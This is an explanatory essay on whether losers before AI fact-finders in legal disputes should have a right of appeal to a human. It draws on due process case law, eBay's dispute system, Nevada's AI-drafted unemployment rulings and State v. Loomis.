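# Should AI fact-finders in legal disputes be open to appeal to a human?

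## AI fact-finders, appeals and due process

Most legal disputes depend at least partly on what happened, and the fact-finder is whoever decides that. This may be a judge or jury in court, an arbitrator in a private hearing, or an official in a benefits office. An AI fact-finder is an AI system whose output settles a contested fact, either finally or unless a human changes it. An appeal is a request for review by a second decision-maker who can change the decision. Courts and legislatures now have to decide whether a person who loses before an AI fact-finder has a right to appeal to a human.

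Heavy caseloads are the main pressure on courts to use AI to decide cases. In *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?*, Ehrlich (2026) told trial lawyers that generative AI can already read both sides' papers and draft a tentative ruling, and that overburdened courts will probably find this irresistible.

### A dispute about tiles

Suppose a customer pays a contractor $4,000 to tile a kitchen floor. Four months later, a dozen tiles have cracked or come loose. The customer wants the money back, saying the contractor laid the tiles badly. The contractor says the work was sound and that a leaking dishwasher soaked the floor. Both have photographs, and there is a string of text messages, but nobody else saw the work.

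The customer and the contractor disagree partly about facts: how much adhesive went under the tiles, whether the dishwasher leaked, and when. These questions about the past have answers, even if nobody can now discover them. Other questions are about law, and no photograph can answer them: whether the contract promised competent work or a floor that lasts, and whether a contractor who notices damp must warn the customer. Whether the tiles were "laid badly" is a question of both fact and law, because it joins a fact (adhesive under half of each tile) to a standard (what a competent tiler would have done). The line between fact and law is also partly a matter of convention. English courts class the content of foreign law as fact, though fact "of a special kind", as Popplewell (2026) explained in *Kerish International Motors Agency v Opel Automobile GmbH*, an appeal about Palestinian commercial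 law.

Predictions are different again because they concern what will happen, such as whether the remaining tiles will lift next winter or whether this contractor will botch the next job. A risk score, such as the one in the Wisconsin sentencing case *State v. Loomis*, is a prediction of this kind, a statistical estimate of how likely a person is to do something. A string of old complaints might support a forecast about the contractor's future work, but it does not establish what happened to this floor. English family courts distinguish predictions from findings about the past with some care. Before a judge may take a child to be at risk, somebody has to prove that something has already happened, a House of Lords rule reported in Family Law's *Standard of proof in care proceedings is balance of probabilities* (2008).

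### How sure the fact-finder must be

The standard of proof is how confident a fact-finder must be to treat a disputed fact as true. In the tile dispute it is the balance of probabilities, which American lawyers call the preponderance of the evidence, so the customer must show that the tiles were more likely than not laid badly. In *In re B (Children)* (2008), a case about alleged abuse within a family, Lord Hoffmann compared the law to a binary system whose only values are 0 and 1, and said "There is no room for a finding that it might have happened." The customer bears the burden of proof because they are making the claim, so they lose if the judge remains in doubt.

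English civil law applies this standard however grave the allegation, and the UK Supreme Court called the point settled for child-care cases in 2009. American law requires stronger proof in some kinds of case. Criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, and confining someone to a mental hospital requires a standard between the civil and criminal ones, as the Federalist Society explains in its summary of *Addington v. Texas* (1979).

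A machine's output is often a probability, and the binary rule discards most of that information, so scores of 55% and 95% produce the same finding. Suppose the system is well calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match how often the thing turns out to be true. If it scores 100 tile disputes at 60% for the customer, the law requires the fact-finder to decide all 100 for the customer, and about 40 of those findings will be false. The same is true of human judges, although they don't write down a probability. The existence of wrong findings therefore doesn't show by itself that losers need an appeal. The case for an appeal depends on whether a second look would pick out the 40 false findings.

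### Four roles for a machine

A court or a company could use a machine in the tile dispute in four ways.

A court could use AI to supply one piece of evidence. In a dispute over a tiled floor, for example, software might compare photographs of the floor with thousands of others and estimate an 80% chance of poor adhesive coverage. A judge would then weigh that estimate alongside other evidence, such as text messages. The contractor could challenge the estimate much as he would challenge an expert witness. He might argue that the software was trained on ceramic tiles and these are slate. The *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), a handbook for American judges from the National Academies and Federal Judicial Center, includes the question of whether a model is being used in the case for the purpose it was designed for.

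Alternatively, the machine could process the whole file and draft a finding for a judge to sign, for example that the contractor used too little adhesive. This keeps a human in the loop, because a person must approve the output before it takes effect. The known danger is automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) brings out a less obvious problem: the loser now has to understand how the judge used the draft as well as how the machine arrived at it. This matters because the judge may have misused a good draft or corrected a poor one.

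In the third arrangement, the machine decides, subject to appeal. Its finding takes effect and the contractor owes $4,000 unless he asks for a human to review it within, say, 14 days. The loser therefore has to act to stop the finding, whereas a draft has no effect until a judge signs it.

The machine's decision could also be final, with no human able to change it. American courts enforce arbitration awards (arbitrators' binding decisions) under the Federal Arbitration Act. Evans (2026), in *The Silicon Arbiter*, concludes that under the Act as it stands, courts cannot enforce awards that a machine makes without human involvement. That may restrain companies less than it seems to, because an online marketplace that still holds the customer's $4,000 can pay it to either side without going to court.

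These roles are hard to separate in practice. Whatever the rules call the arrangement, a judge who signs two hundred AI drafts a day without opening a file has let the AI decide those cases.

### What an appeal looks at

A right of appeal can mean either a fresh hearing or deferential review. In a fresh hearing, which lawyers call *de novo*, the reviewer looks at the photographs, perhaps hears both sides, and decides the case as though there had been no earlier finding. In deferential review, the reviewer overturns a finding only for a clear or serious error, so the contractor could lose even if the reviewer would have believed him.

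The US Supreme Court set out the standard American account of deference to a trial judge's findings of fact in *Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985). A city had passed over the only woman among eight applicants for recreation director. The trial judge found sex discrimination, but the appeal court reweighed the evidence and disagreed. The Supreme Court restored the original finding. Justice White wrote that both readings of the evidence were plausible, and that an appeal court may step in only with a "definite and firm conviction that a mistake has been committed". The English test is at least as strict. As Popplewell put it in July 2026, an appeal court may step in only if no reasonable judge could have reached the decision.

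Both judges, White and Popplewell, give reasons for appeal courts to defer to trial judges on the facts. They start with witnesses, since the trial judge heard the tone of voice and the appeal court has only a transcript. White adds that trial judges get good at finding facts through practice, and that the parties have already spent their effort persuading one judge. Popplewell adds that a judge who has lived with a case for days knows it better than an appeal court that looks at only parts of it, and that written findings never capture every nuance behind them. Both also argue that doing the work twice takes a lot of resources and seldom changes the answer, which would be a reason to defer even if the trial judge had no advantages.

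These reasons for deference do not all apply equally when an AI replaces the trial judge. If the tile dispute was decided entirely on uploaded documents, the AI observed no demeanour, and a human reviewer can see everything it processed. People deferred to a judge's unwritten impressions because they trusted the judge's experience, and that trust does not automatically extend to software. Familiarity with the file may be a reason to defer to the AI. Its practice at finding facts counts only as far as its measured accuracy supports. The expense of a second hearing is as strong a reason for deference as before.

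In *Rethinking Appellate Review in the Age of AI-Assisted Judicial Decisions*, the American judge Schlegel suggests that appeal courts should perhaps review all AI-assisted findings afresh, but concedes that this would add to their workload and could slow them down. "Why would we ever give deference to a bot?" Schlegel asks. The argument is strongest where appeal courts defer because the original fact-finder watched the witnesses. But White held that appeal courts must defer even when the evidence is entirely documentary, so the fact that a machine never saw anyone testify is not enough to justify fresh review.

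The trial judge in *Anderson* had asked the winning side's lawyers to draft the findings, which is a close human parallel to using a machine's draft. White criticised judges who copy such drafts word for word, but upheld these findings because the judge had first set out the essential conclusions, the other side had responded to the draft at length, and the final version differed considerably from it. A court could check for the same three things when a judge signs a machine's draft.

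### What due process requires

Due process is the fair procedure that the state owes a person before it takes away liberty, property or a legal right. The Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments to the US Constitution require it. It usually includes notice, a chance to be heard, a neutral decision-maker and, in most settings, reasons for the decision. Brennan (1970) gives the fullest list in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, where the Supreme Court considered how New York City stopped welfare payments. A caseworker who doubted someone's eligibility recommended a cut-off, a supervisor approved it, and the recipient had seven days to object in writing. The Court found this inadequate and held that, before payments stopped, recipients had to be able to appear in person before someone who had taken no part in the original decision, speak, and question the witnesses against them. The decision-maker had to give reasons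 and cite the evidence, but did not have to write a full legal opinion.

Machines can meet many of these requirements. A system can send notice, accept evidence and generate reasons, although it is harder to tell whether those reasons reflect how it reached the result. The bar on prior involvement looks like a problem for any company whose appeal is a second run of the same model. Neither Brennan nor the judges who later narrowed *Goldberg* considered whether the decider had to be human, because at the time only a human could do the job.

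The narrowing came in Powell (1976), in *Mathews v. Eldridge*. George Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 a state agency reviewed his questionnaire and medical reports, decided he was no longer disabled, and his payments stopped. He could have had the agency reconsider the case afresh, then a hearing before an administrative law judge, then review in a court bound to accept any finding with substantial evidence behind it. He argued that the hearing had to come first. Powell weighed three factors:

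- the private interest at stake;
- the risk that the existing procedure will take it away wrongly, and how much an extra safeguard would reduce that risk;
- the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard.

Eldridge lost. Powell thought the interim harm was smaller than in welfare cases because disability benefits do not depend on poverty, even though claimants waited more than a year for a hearing and decision. He also reasoned that the evidence was mostly doctors' reports, which can be assessed on paper, and that extra hearings would cost money that might otherwise go to deserving claimants. Brennan dissented, noting that the Eldridges' home had been foreclosed on, their furniture had been repossessed, and the family was sleeping in one bed.

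The dispute over error rates in Mathews v. Eldridge is relevant to judging an AI fact-finder by how often its decisions are reversed on appeal. The reversal rate was 58.6% of the reconsideration decisions that people appealed, but 3.3% overall. Justice Powell gave neither figure much weight, partly because claimants could add new evidence as they went, so a reversal did not prove that the earlier decision was wrong on the evidence then in the file. He also wrote that due process rules follow the risk of error in "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions". That reasoning supports using a machine with a good average record, even though it gives less protection to people whose cases are unusual.

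Suppose a public small claims court lets a machine decide the tile dispute. The private interest is $4,000, which matters to both households. An error either way takes money from someone, so caution cannot simply mean favouring the defendant. The risk of error depends on the evidence. Photographs of bare adhesive are much like Eldridge's medical reports, but if the case depends on whether the customer mentioned the leak in a phone call, the machine must decide whom to believe, and Brennan thought writing a wholly unsatisfactory basis for that. Half a day of a judge's time could cost a good part of the sum in dispute. The balance probably favours a short human hearing for those who ask, rather than an automatic one in every case.

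A person about to lose welfare payments has a much stronger claim. The loss can leave them unable to pay for food or rent, and a refund months later does not undo that. A brief conversation might also expose the error. Bellovin's *Contestability* recounts *Barry v. Lyon* (2016), in which Michigan denied people assistance because a database, with no AI involved, wrongly listed them as having outstanding felony warrants. They sued and won on due process grounds. In such cases the factors favor a human hearing before the payments stop. For disability benefits that rest on medical files, *Mathews* supports a hearing afterwards, though a shorter wait makes that easier to defend.

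The three factors allow safeguards other than a hearing to be weighed. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) observes that when one of thousands of human adjudicators has a peculiar bias, correcting a single decision on appeal barely improves the system, whereas an agency could test and correct one central AI system as a whole. Such testing might lower the risk of error at less cost than hearings, but it would not give a person any way to argue that the AI had got her case wrong. Contestability is the practical power to challenge a decision and have it changed if it is wrong, and Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* treats it as a constitutional requirement across much of American government.

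However, the Constitution's due process guarantee limits only the government. The Fourteenth Amendment says "nor shall any State deprive", and Powell wrote of limits on "governmental decisions". When a court orders the contractor to pay, the state is acting, even though both parties are private. A marketplace that settles the same dispute under its own terms of service is not a state actor, so it owes the parties only what contract, consumer and arbitration law require. (European law, by contrast, gives people some rights to human review against private companies too.) *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) proposes to fill the gap with a separate appeal unit inside the company and an outside ombudsman, tribunal or regulator above it. The aim is legitimacy, which gives people reason to accept a decision even when they lose.

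### Four positions

There are roughly four views on this question. Some people hold that a human must find the facts, and that a machine may help but never decide. Others would let a machine decide first if the loser can take the case to a human, and *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) counts this option as an important safeguard. A third group says a machine may decide if both parties knowingly agreed to it. A fourth argues that the law owes people an accurate decision, from a machine if the machine is better, and that a human hearing has value only so far as it makes decisions more accurate.

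## AI in online dispute resolution, small claims and benefit appeals

Online dispute resolution means handling a dispute wholly or mainly through software, without a physical hearing. Shopping sites have done this for more than twenty years, mostly with fixed rules rather than what people would now call AI. The software may only help two people negotiate, or it may decide who gets the money, and accounts of these systems often don't distinguish between the two.

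### eBay's 60 million disputes

The best-known example is eBay. In *The implications of the development of artificial intelligence on the judiciary*, Vos (2026) told a Sydney audience that eBay decides 60 million disputes a year within 24 hours and reportedly resolves 90% of them without human intervention. Vos is Master of the Rolls, the head of civil justice in England and Wales, so people are likely to repeat the figure.

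Both numbers go back at least to November 2010, when they appeared on a slide in *Using Technology to Manage High Volume Caseloads* (2010), a talk by Rule, who then ran dispute resolution for eBay and its payment company, PayPal. Rule repeated the 60 million in *Quantifying the Economic Benefits of Effective Redress* (2013) and in *Designing a Global Online Dispute Resolution System* (2017), which cites a BBC story from 2015. eBay and PayPal separated that year, so the count may describe a combined business that no longer exists. Today's number could be well above or below it.

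The 2010 slide also included a line, missing from Vos's version, stating that the parties settled most cases amicably. When a seller agrees to refund a buyer, nobody has found any facts. "Resolved entirely by software" must often mean that software carried messages between two people who then agreed, and the slide does not separate those cases from the ones in which software ruled for one side. Saying that eBay "decides" 60 million disputes is therefore an overstatement.

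Rule describes the process as a staircase. Suppose a buyer receives a box of broken tiles. The buyer first picks from set options to say what went wrong, and the software uses the answers to write the buyer's opening message. eBay didn't give buyers a blank text box because it had found that an angry first message usually set the tone for the rest of the exchange. Buyer and seller then negotiate online. If they fail, either can ask for a decision, which in Rule's time came from eBay and PayPal. Staffing this process with people was never realistic, because sixty million disputes a year shared among 1,000 mediators would be 60,000 each, or about 240 every working day.

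eBay confirmed in 2015 that algorithms settle some cases that meet specific criteria, according to *Computers rule on some eBay UK disputes* (2015), an article on ChannelX, a news site for online sellers. These would be cases with simple facts, such as whether a payment arrived or whether the seller provided tracking. eBay added that the algorithms follow the same process as its customer service agents, so an agent would reach the same result. eBay presumably meant this to reassure people, but it is also a reason to doubt the value of an appeal to an agent. ChannelX pointed out that a human without discretion is little better than a machine, and an agent who applies the same rules to the same file will repeat the machine's mistake.

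New evidence could also change the result. eBay gives cross-border sellers 30 days to appeal and requires new information, such as tracking details or proof that a returned item went to the wrong address. It usually answers within 48 hours, and its answer is final. eBay does not specify on its help page whether a person or a program reviews the appeal.

A seller who gets no appeal may have nowhere else to complain. In 2026 the Financial Ombudsman Service, the British body that handles complaints against financial firms, decided a complaint from an eBay seller, Miss C, who had lost both her item and the money for it (*DRN-6195491*). She said she was first told she could appeal and then told she could not. The ombudsman accepted that she had suffered a loss but could do nothing about the refund, because the decision was made by eBay's marketplace, which is a separate company from its regulated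 payments business. The ombudsman did not record whether a person or an algorithm had ruled against her, and the answer would not have changed the result.

eBay's process for unpaid items was more fully automated. A seller reported that a buyer had not paid, the buyer had seven days to respond, and the seller could end the discussion by giving the buyer a "strike". Too many strikes in a short period led to automatic suspension. Buyers could appeal by filling in a form, and Rule reveals that eBay granted every first appeal automatically, without telling them so. A person looked only at second appeals. Since 98% of appeals concerned a first strike, millions of cases a year produced only a few thousand for staff to read.

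Granting every first appeal costs little and reverses every mistaken first strike that a buyer appeals, although it also reverses the deserved ones. It works because one strike does little harm and the penalty grows with repeated strikes. It would make no sense for the $4,000 tile dispute, where whoever lost would get the money just by appealing.

eBay brought in outside experts when the facts were harder. Car sellers complained that buyers were threatening them with bad reviews to extract money, and judging these complaints took knowledge of both the sale and car repair. Three outside organisations supplied the evaluators, eBay assigned cases to them in rotation, and whoever filed the complaint paid $130. One ground for discounting a review was "clear and convincing evidence" that it was factually wrong, which is a higher standard than the balance of probabilities. Few people would pay $130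 to argue over a typical eBay dispute, which Rule puts at about $100.

Rule also tested whether losing drove buyers away. In the 2013 article, he compared buyers' spending in the three months before and after a given month. Spending by buyers with no dispute rose to 108% of its earlier level, compared with 114% for buyers who filed a dispute and 117% for those who settled amicably. Even buyers who lost increased their spending by more than buyers with no dispute. The exception was buyers whose cases took more than six weeks, who made up less than 1% of the accounts studied.

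The result suggests that buyers in small disputes care a lot about speed, but it is weaker evidence that they thought the decisions were fair. Nobody assigned buyers to disputes at random, and people who bother to file may already be more committed to the site. The study also left out sellers, who lose when eBay orders a refund. Rule had built the system and by then ran a company that sold similar ones.

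### The European rule on platform complaints

European Union law requires some human involvement when the dispute is with the platform itself. Article 20 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online services, applies when a platform removes a user's content or suspends an account because it thinks the user broke the law or the platform's terms. The platform may automate that first decision. The user then has at least six months to complain, free of charge, and the platform must reverse the decision if the complaint shows it was wrong. Qualified staff must supervise complaint handling, and the platform may not decide complaints solely by automated means. The smallest companies are generally exempt.

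"Supervise" could mean reading each complaint afresh or approving a long list of machine-written answers, so Article 20 is weaker than a right to a fresh hearing by a human. It would help a seller whose listing eBay had taken down as fraudulent, but it doesn't cover the argument between a buyer and a seller about broken tiles.

The Act also makes platforms publish how many complaints they receive and how often they reverse their decisions. These reversal rates are as easy to misread as the ones in *Mathews v. Eldridge*. A high rate might mean that the automated system makes many mistakes, but it might equally mean that the reviewers are thorough or that only people with strong cases complain.

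### British Columbia's tribunal and Estonia's "robot judge"

The Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia, Canada, is a public body that handles small claims online. People often cite it alongside eBay, but its software does much less than eBay's and finds no facts. A tool called the Solution Explorer asks people questions about their problem, explains the law that applies and helps them write to the other side. If they go on to make a claim, they can negotiate online, and a member of staff may help them settle. If that fails, a human tribunal member decides the case, usually on written evidence.

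The province narrowed the tribunal's appeal route in 2022. Before then, someone who lost a small claim could file an objection and have a provincial court hear the case afresh. The loser must now ask the Supreme Court of British Columbia for judicial review, in which a judge mainly checks whether the tribunal acted lawfully and gives its findings of fact considerable deference. The province made this change to a system in which humans decide, so a legislature that later let software make the findings would need to consider whether the same deference was still justified.

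Estonia's reputation for going much further comes from a mistaken news story. In March 2019 Wired reported that the Estonian justice ministry wanted a "robot judge" for claims under €7,000, and many articles on AI and law repeated the claim. In a 2022 statement headed "Estonia does not develop AI Judge", the ministry said that there had never been such a project, or even the ambition for one, and that it was interested in automating steps in court procedure.

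### Nevada's drafted rulings

In Nevada, generative AI drafts rulings in unemployment benefit appeals. When the state's employment department refuses a claim, the claimant can appeal to an official called a referee. The referee holds a hearing by video, with evidence and witnesses, so claimants still speak to a human decision-maker, as the Supreme Court required for welfare recipients in *Goldberg v. Kelly*. After the hearing, the AI processes the transcript and documents, looks up the relevant law and writes a ruling for the referee to check and sign.

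The state built the tool on a Google service. According to Gizmodo's *Google's AI will help decide whether unemployed workers get benefits*, the state connected an existing model to a database of Nevada unemployment law and past appeals instead of training a new one. The model retrieves passages from that database as it writes. This should reduce invented legal citations, but it does not help decide which witness to believe.

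The department wanted the tool because of delays. During the pandemic it built up a backlog of more than 40,000 appeals, as its chief information officer, Carl Stanfield, explained in Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025). He said the AI took two minutes to produce a decision and the referee took another three to five to check it. The state estimated that the process was four times faster. The Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation's award entry, *Transforming Public Service* (2025), likewise claimed that decision times had fallen by up to 75%.

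These claims are hard to reconcile with later reporting. In March 2026 the department was still testing the tool on old appeals and planned to start using it within weeks, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*. In tests the tool had sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law or missed some of the documents. The department's director, Christopher Sewell, said these faults had been fixed, but that teaching the tool to make accurate rulings was "taking a lot longer than we thought". If this reporting is right, the 2025 figures probably came from trials rather than from rulings that claimants received.

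The time savings also look smaller in the 2026 account. A department spokesperson told The Nevada Independent that human review could add 10 to 30 minutes to the five minutes the AI needs. Stanfield had said that a referee could write a very simple ruling unaided in 15 minutes, so the tool may save no time on easy cases. It could save most of a day on a case with many witnesses. But a hearing can last five hours, and a referee can't reread that transcript in half an hour, so they have to rely on memory to notice what the draft gets wrong or leaves out.

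The $2.6 million contract requires the tool to reach decisions that state workers judge correct nine times out of ten. In 1,000 appeals, a tool that only just met this target would produce 100 drafts that staff thought wrong. That would be tolerable if referees caught nearly all of them. In The Nevada Independent's *Wrong answers, faster*, the human resources consultant Bryan Driscoll doubts that they will, because a referee who keeps rejecting drafts will look like a bottleneck in a process designed for speed. Driscoll also objects that claimants cannot opt out and may not know that an AI is involved.

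A factual mistake that the referee misses is hard to undo. Suppose a waiter says he was fired, his employer says he quit, and the department believes the employer and refuses benefits. The referee hears them both, the AI drafts a finding that the waiter quit, and the referee signs it. The waiter has 11 days to appeal to a Board of Review, under the Nevada Revised Statutes' *Notice of decision of Appeal Tribunal; time for further appeal* (2021). But the statutes' *Appeal to Board of Review* gives him a right to be heard there only if the referee changed the department's original decision. Since the referee upheld it, the Board can refuse to take the case.

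A court would not help much either. *Judicial review of decision of Board of Review*, in the Nevada Revised Statutes, requires the court to accept the Board's findings of fact if evidence supports them and there was no fraud, and limits the court to questions of law. The employer's testimony would probably count as such evidence. For someone who loses twice in this way, the referee who signs the draft is the last human guaranteed to consider the facts. The state wrote these rules for findings that referees wrote themselves, so the rules would be worth reconsidering even if the tool turned out to be accurate.

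*Lawmakers propose oversight for state, local agencies using AI* (Lyle, 2026) reported that the department was using the tool for appeals by September 2026. State senator Dina Neal said that nobody had yet reviewed how often it failed or how often automation bias had affected the result. Another senator, Edgar Flores, said lawmakers had heard of people who tried to speak to a person during an appeal and could not. That account is hard to reconcile with a process in which a referee holds every hearing, and an audit could establish what happened. Neal plans to seek an audit if agencies insist that there are no problems, and lawmakers will consider an oversight bill in the session that begins in February 2027.

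### The expected surge in English claims

English judges expect AI to bring many more small claims to court, mainly because it removes a cost that kept people out. Someone owed £2,000 could easily spend more than that on a lawyer, and without one may not have known how to set out a claim. *AI and Civil Justice* (Briggs, 2026) describes how a chatbot can now turn a rambling account of a grievance into a passable claim for little or nothing. Briggs, a UK Supreme Court justice, expects a "tsunami" of small and medium-sized claims from people without lawyers.

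The rise in claims may already have begun. In February 2026 Vos warned of a sharp rise in civil, family and tribunal claims, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Courts must prepare for a surge in AI-generated claims*. By August Vos thought it clear that people were bringing more cases than before chatbots became widely available, though this was a senior judge's observation rather than a count. Vos also reported that colleagues find many of the AI-written arguments better than what people without lawyers used to produce, so some of the extra claims will be good ones that people would once have dropped.

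AI has sped up the writing of claims much more than the judging of them. A chatbot can draft a claim in seconds, but court staff and judges need far longer just to read it. Briggs says that the civil courts once made a surplus of about £100 million a year, which might have paid for more judges, but lost it in the pandemic. Taxpayers are unlikely to replace that money while the criminal courts have a serious backlog of their own. Briggs also does not think that courts can or should raise fees to keep claims down, citing the 2017 *Unison* case, in which the Supreme Court struck down employment tribunal fees because they obstructed access to justice.

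Courts have also started using AI themselves, in a small way. Briggs mentions a tax judge who said in a 2025 decision that he had used AI to help produce it. But Briggs doubts that summaries and research tools will raise productivity nearly enough, so he thinks the public will have to decide whether machines should judge some cases themselves. The most likely candidates are disputes over things like a second-hand kettle sold on eBay.

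Courts can come to rely on AI under this sort of pressure, as in Brazil, which has a backlog of about 80 million cases. Briggs cites research that Brazilian judges issue an average of nine decisions per working day. They may use AI after training, but are personally responsible for their decisions if they use a commercial chatbot instead of the court's own tools. The court's internal system must record any use of AI, but the judge need not mention it in the written decision. Someone who loses a case may therefore not learn from the ruling that AI helped to write it, which makes it harder to appeal on the basis of the AI's mistakes.

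Vos thinks the right to a human judge is so deeply rooted in the constitution that English courts could not hand small claims to a machine without legislation. Private arbitration is less restricted, and the American Arbitration Association already offers an AI that drafts awards for a human arbitrator to review. If Parliament considered letting machines decide court cases, Vos expects there would be disagreement over what to change, including whether to keep a final appeal to a human judge in every case.

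## State v. Loomis and the right to challenge a risk score

The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) is the best-known American ruling on whether due process lets a court use a risk score when nobody in the courtroom can examine how it was calculated. A human judge sentenced Loomis and human judges heard his appeal, but none of them knew how the software had rated him high risk.

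### The plea, the scores and the sentence

Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, believed that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting and charged him with five offences, including recklessly endangering safety and possessing a short-barrelled gun. Loomis said he had driven the car only after the shooting. He pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The prosecution agreed to drop the other three but have them "read in", which in Wisconsin means the judge may still consider them when sentencing.

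The judge ordered a background report, which came with scores from COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a program developed by Northpointe. COMPAS takes information from a defendant's criminal file and an interview, compares it with data on other offenders, and rates risk from one to ten, with separate scores for pretrial risk, reoffending in general and violent reoffending. Loomis scored high on all three. The report included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone went to prison.

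The prosecutor cited the scores anyway. Judge Scott Horne told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community". Horne ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, his record under earlier supervision, and "the risk assessment tools that have been utilized". He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five years of supervision. The maximum for the two offences was seventeen and a half years.

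Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, and the request went back to Horne. A psychologist, David Thompson, testified for Loomis that a judge reading a COMPAS score couldn't tell whether it compared the defendant with people in Wisconsin, New York or California. Horne replied that he had used the scores only to corroborate his own view and would have imposed exactly the same sentence without them. The state supreme court upheld his decision without dissent.

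### The three due process arguments

Loomis argued first that he could not check whether the scores were accurate, because Northpointe treats its formula as a trade secret. Defendants have a due process right to be sentenced on accurate information. He relied on *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), in which a judge had imposed a death sentence partly because of a confidential report that the defence never saw. Justice Ann Walsh Bradley, writing for the Wisconsin Supreme Court, thought the comparison imperfect, because Loomis had the same copy of the COMPAS report as Horne, the sentencing judge. The report listed 21 questions and answers about his record, including 12 earlier arrests and at least five returns to custody while on parole. Loomis could have corrected any wrong answer and argued from other evidence that the scores were too high.

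He also argued that COMPAS describes groups, whereas a sentence has to fit the individual. Thompson compared it to the way insurers assess drivers, and Northpointe's own guide states that the tool does not make predictions about individuals. Wisconsin's corrections department acknowledges that a young, unemployed person who was first arrested at an early age and has a history of failing on supervision will get a medium or high score for risk of violence, even if they have never committed a violent offence. It expects its staff to disagree with the scores in about 10% of cases. Bradley accepted that a sentence determined by COMPAS would raise a due process problem, but she thought that a judge who weighed the score with everything else would know more about the defendant.

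The remaining argument was about gender, and here the two sides could not agree on what the software did. Loomis believed that being male raised his score. The state said that COMPAS compared men only with other men, which might have lowered it. The court left this unresolved. Bradley held that taking gender into account makes the scores more accurate, since men reoffend more often than women, and that Loomis had not shown that Horne relied on gender. (He had not claimed a breach of equal protection, the more usual ground for a complaint of sex discrimination.)

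The gender dispute weakens the court's answer about secrecy. How COMPAS treated gender was a factual question about the software that mattered to a constitutional claim, but a defendant could not settle it even with all 21 of his answers in front of him.

### The limits and the written warnings

The court let judges go on using COMPAS to divert low-risk offenders from prison, to help assess whether someone can be supervised safely in the community, and to set the conditions of probation or supervision. They may not use it to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and it may not be the "determinative factor" in deciding whether supervision in the community would be safe. A judge must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

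Any background report that includes COMPAS scores must set out these limits and tell the judge that:

- Northpointe has relied on trade secrecy to withhold how it weighs the factors and calculates the scores;
- the scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders, but not a particular high-risk individual;
- some studies have raised questions about whether the scores classify a disproportionate number of minority offenders as high risk;
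- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change;
- Northpointe developed COMPAS to help corrections staff with treatment, supervision and parole, and not for sentencing.

The limits are hard to apply. When the choice is between prison and probation, a judge who decides that a defendant cannot be supervised safely in the community has decided on prison. If judges can use a low score to keep a defendant out of prison, some defendants will go to prison partly because their scores were not low enough. Horne had listed the scores among his reasons for ruling out probation, but the court concluded that he had given them "little or no weight", largely because he later said so.

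Horne may well have been right that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. Loomis had a long record, and his lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the same sentence if nobody had mentioned COMPAS. But a judge who has seen a risk score cannot easily know what he would have done without it. To win, a defendant has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that the judge relied on something improper, and the best evidence of what the judge relied on is his own account.

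The warnings also give judges no guidance on how much to discount a score. A judge who knows that some studies have raised questions about race still doesn't know whether to treat an eight as a seven or a five. The law professor Danielle Citron, in EPIC's *Wisconsin Supreme Court Upholds Use of Sentencing Algorithms, But Recognizes Risks* (2016), called the court's faith in secret techniques "unwarranted", because automation bias persists even when people suspect a malfunction. Researchers have since tested for this bias in experiments with judges.

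### The concurrences and the refusal in Washington

Chief Justice Patience Roggensack agreed with the result but worried that the majority had used "consider" and "rely" interchangeably. In her view, a judge may consider a COMPAS score, meaning observe it and weigh it with other factors, but relying on it for the sentence would violate due process. The distinction is clear at the extremes but much less clear when a judge is torn between probation and prison and a high score leads the judge to choose prison. If that counts as reliance, judges may consider the scores only when the scores don't affect the sentence. Brookings' *Algorithms and sentencing* rejects this approach and argues that due process should not depend on whether a secret score was "determinative".

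Justice Shirley Abrahamson would have required judges to discuss a tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance on the record, which would give an appeal court something to review. She also acknowledged that her own court understood little about COMPAS. The justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how it worked, and the lawyers had few answers. The court had also turned down Northpointe's offer to file a brief about the tool's history and accuracy. Abrahamson dissented from that decision because, she wrote, the court "needed all the help it could get."

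Loomis then petitioned the U.S. Supreme Court in 2016, and in March 2017 the Court asked the federal government for its views. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae*, filed that May, advised the Court not to take the case. The government agreed that using risk scores at sentencing raised new constitutional questions, but thought this was a poor case for answering them because Horne would have imposed the same sentence anyway. It also wanted lower courts to have more time to consider the issue. The Court refused the petition on June 26, 2017. That refusal did not endorse the Wisconsin decision, which binds only courts in that state.

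### What Loomis could check and what he could not

The U.S. Department of Justice explained more clearly than the Wisconsin court what Loomis was missing. It said he could verify the facts about his record but not the method that turned them into a score. With a secret method, the government's lawyers wrote, there could be a scoring error or a "flawed actuarial approach that a defendant cannot effectively counter" with other evidence. They thought this acceptable because the score had played such a small part. They would have been more worried if the state had withheld the facts behind the score from Loomis, or if the score had been part of a sentencing formula or had set a presumptive prison term.

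Suppose a defendant in Loomis's position finds that the report lists 12 arrests when he has had only seven. He can prove the mistake with court records, and a judge would presumably accept the correction. But he can't tell the judge whether the correction would change his score, or by how much. And if the facts in the report are all correct but the formula gives far too much weight to being arrested young, he has nothing to correct.

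Loomis could instead offer evidence that he is a lower risk than he appears, such as a steady job or a new treatment programme. The Wisconsin court had this in mind when it said that he could challenge the scores. However, it also held that a score describes a group. Evidence that Loomis differs from the rest of the group might persuade a judge to give the score less weight, but it would not show that the score was wrong.

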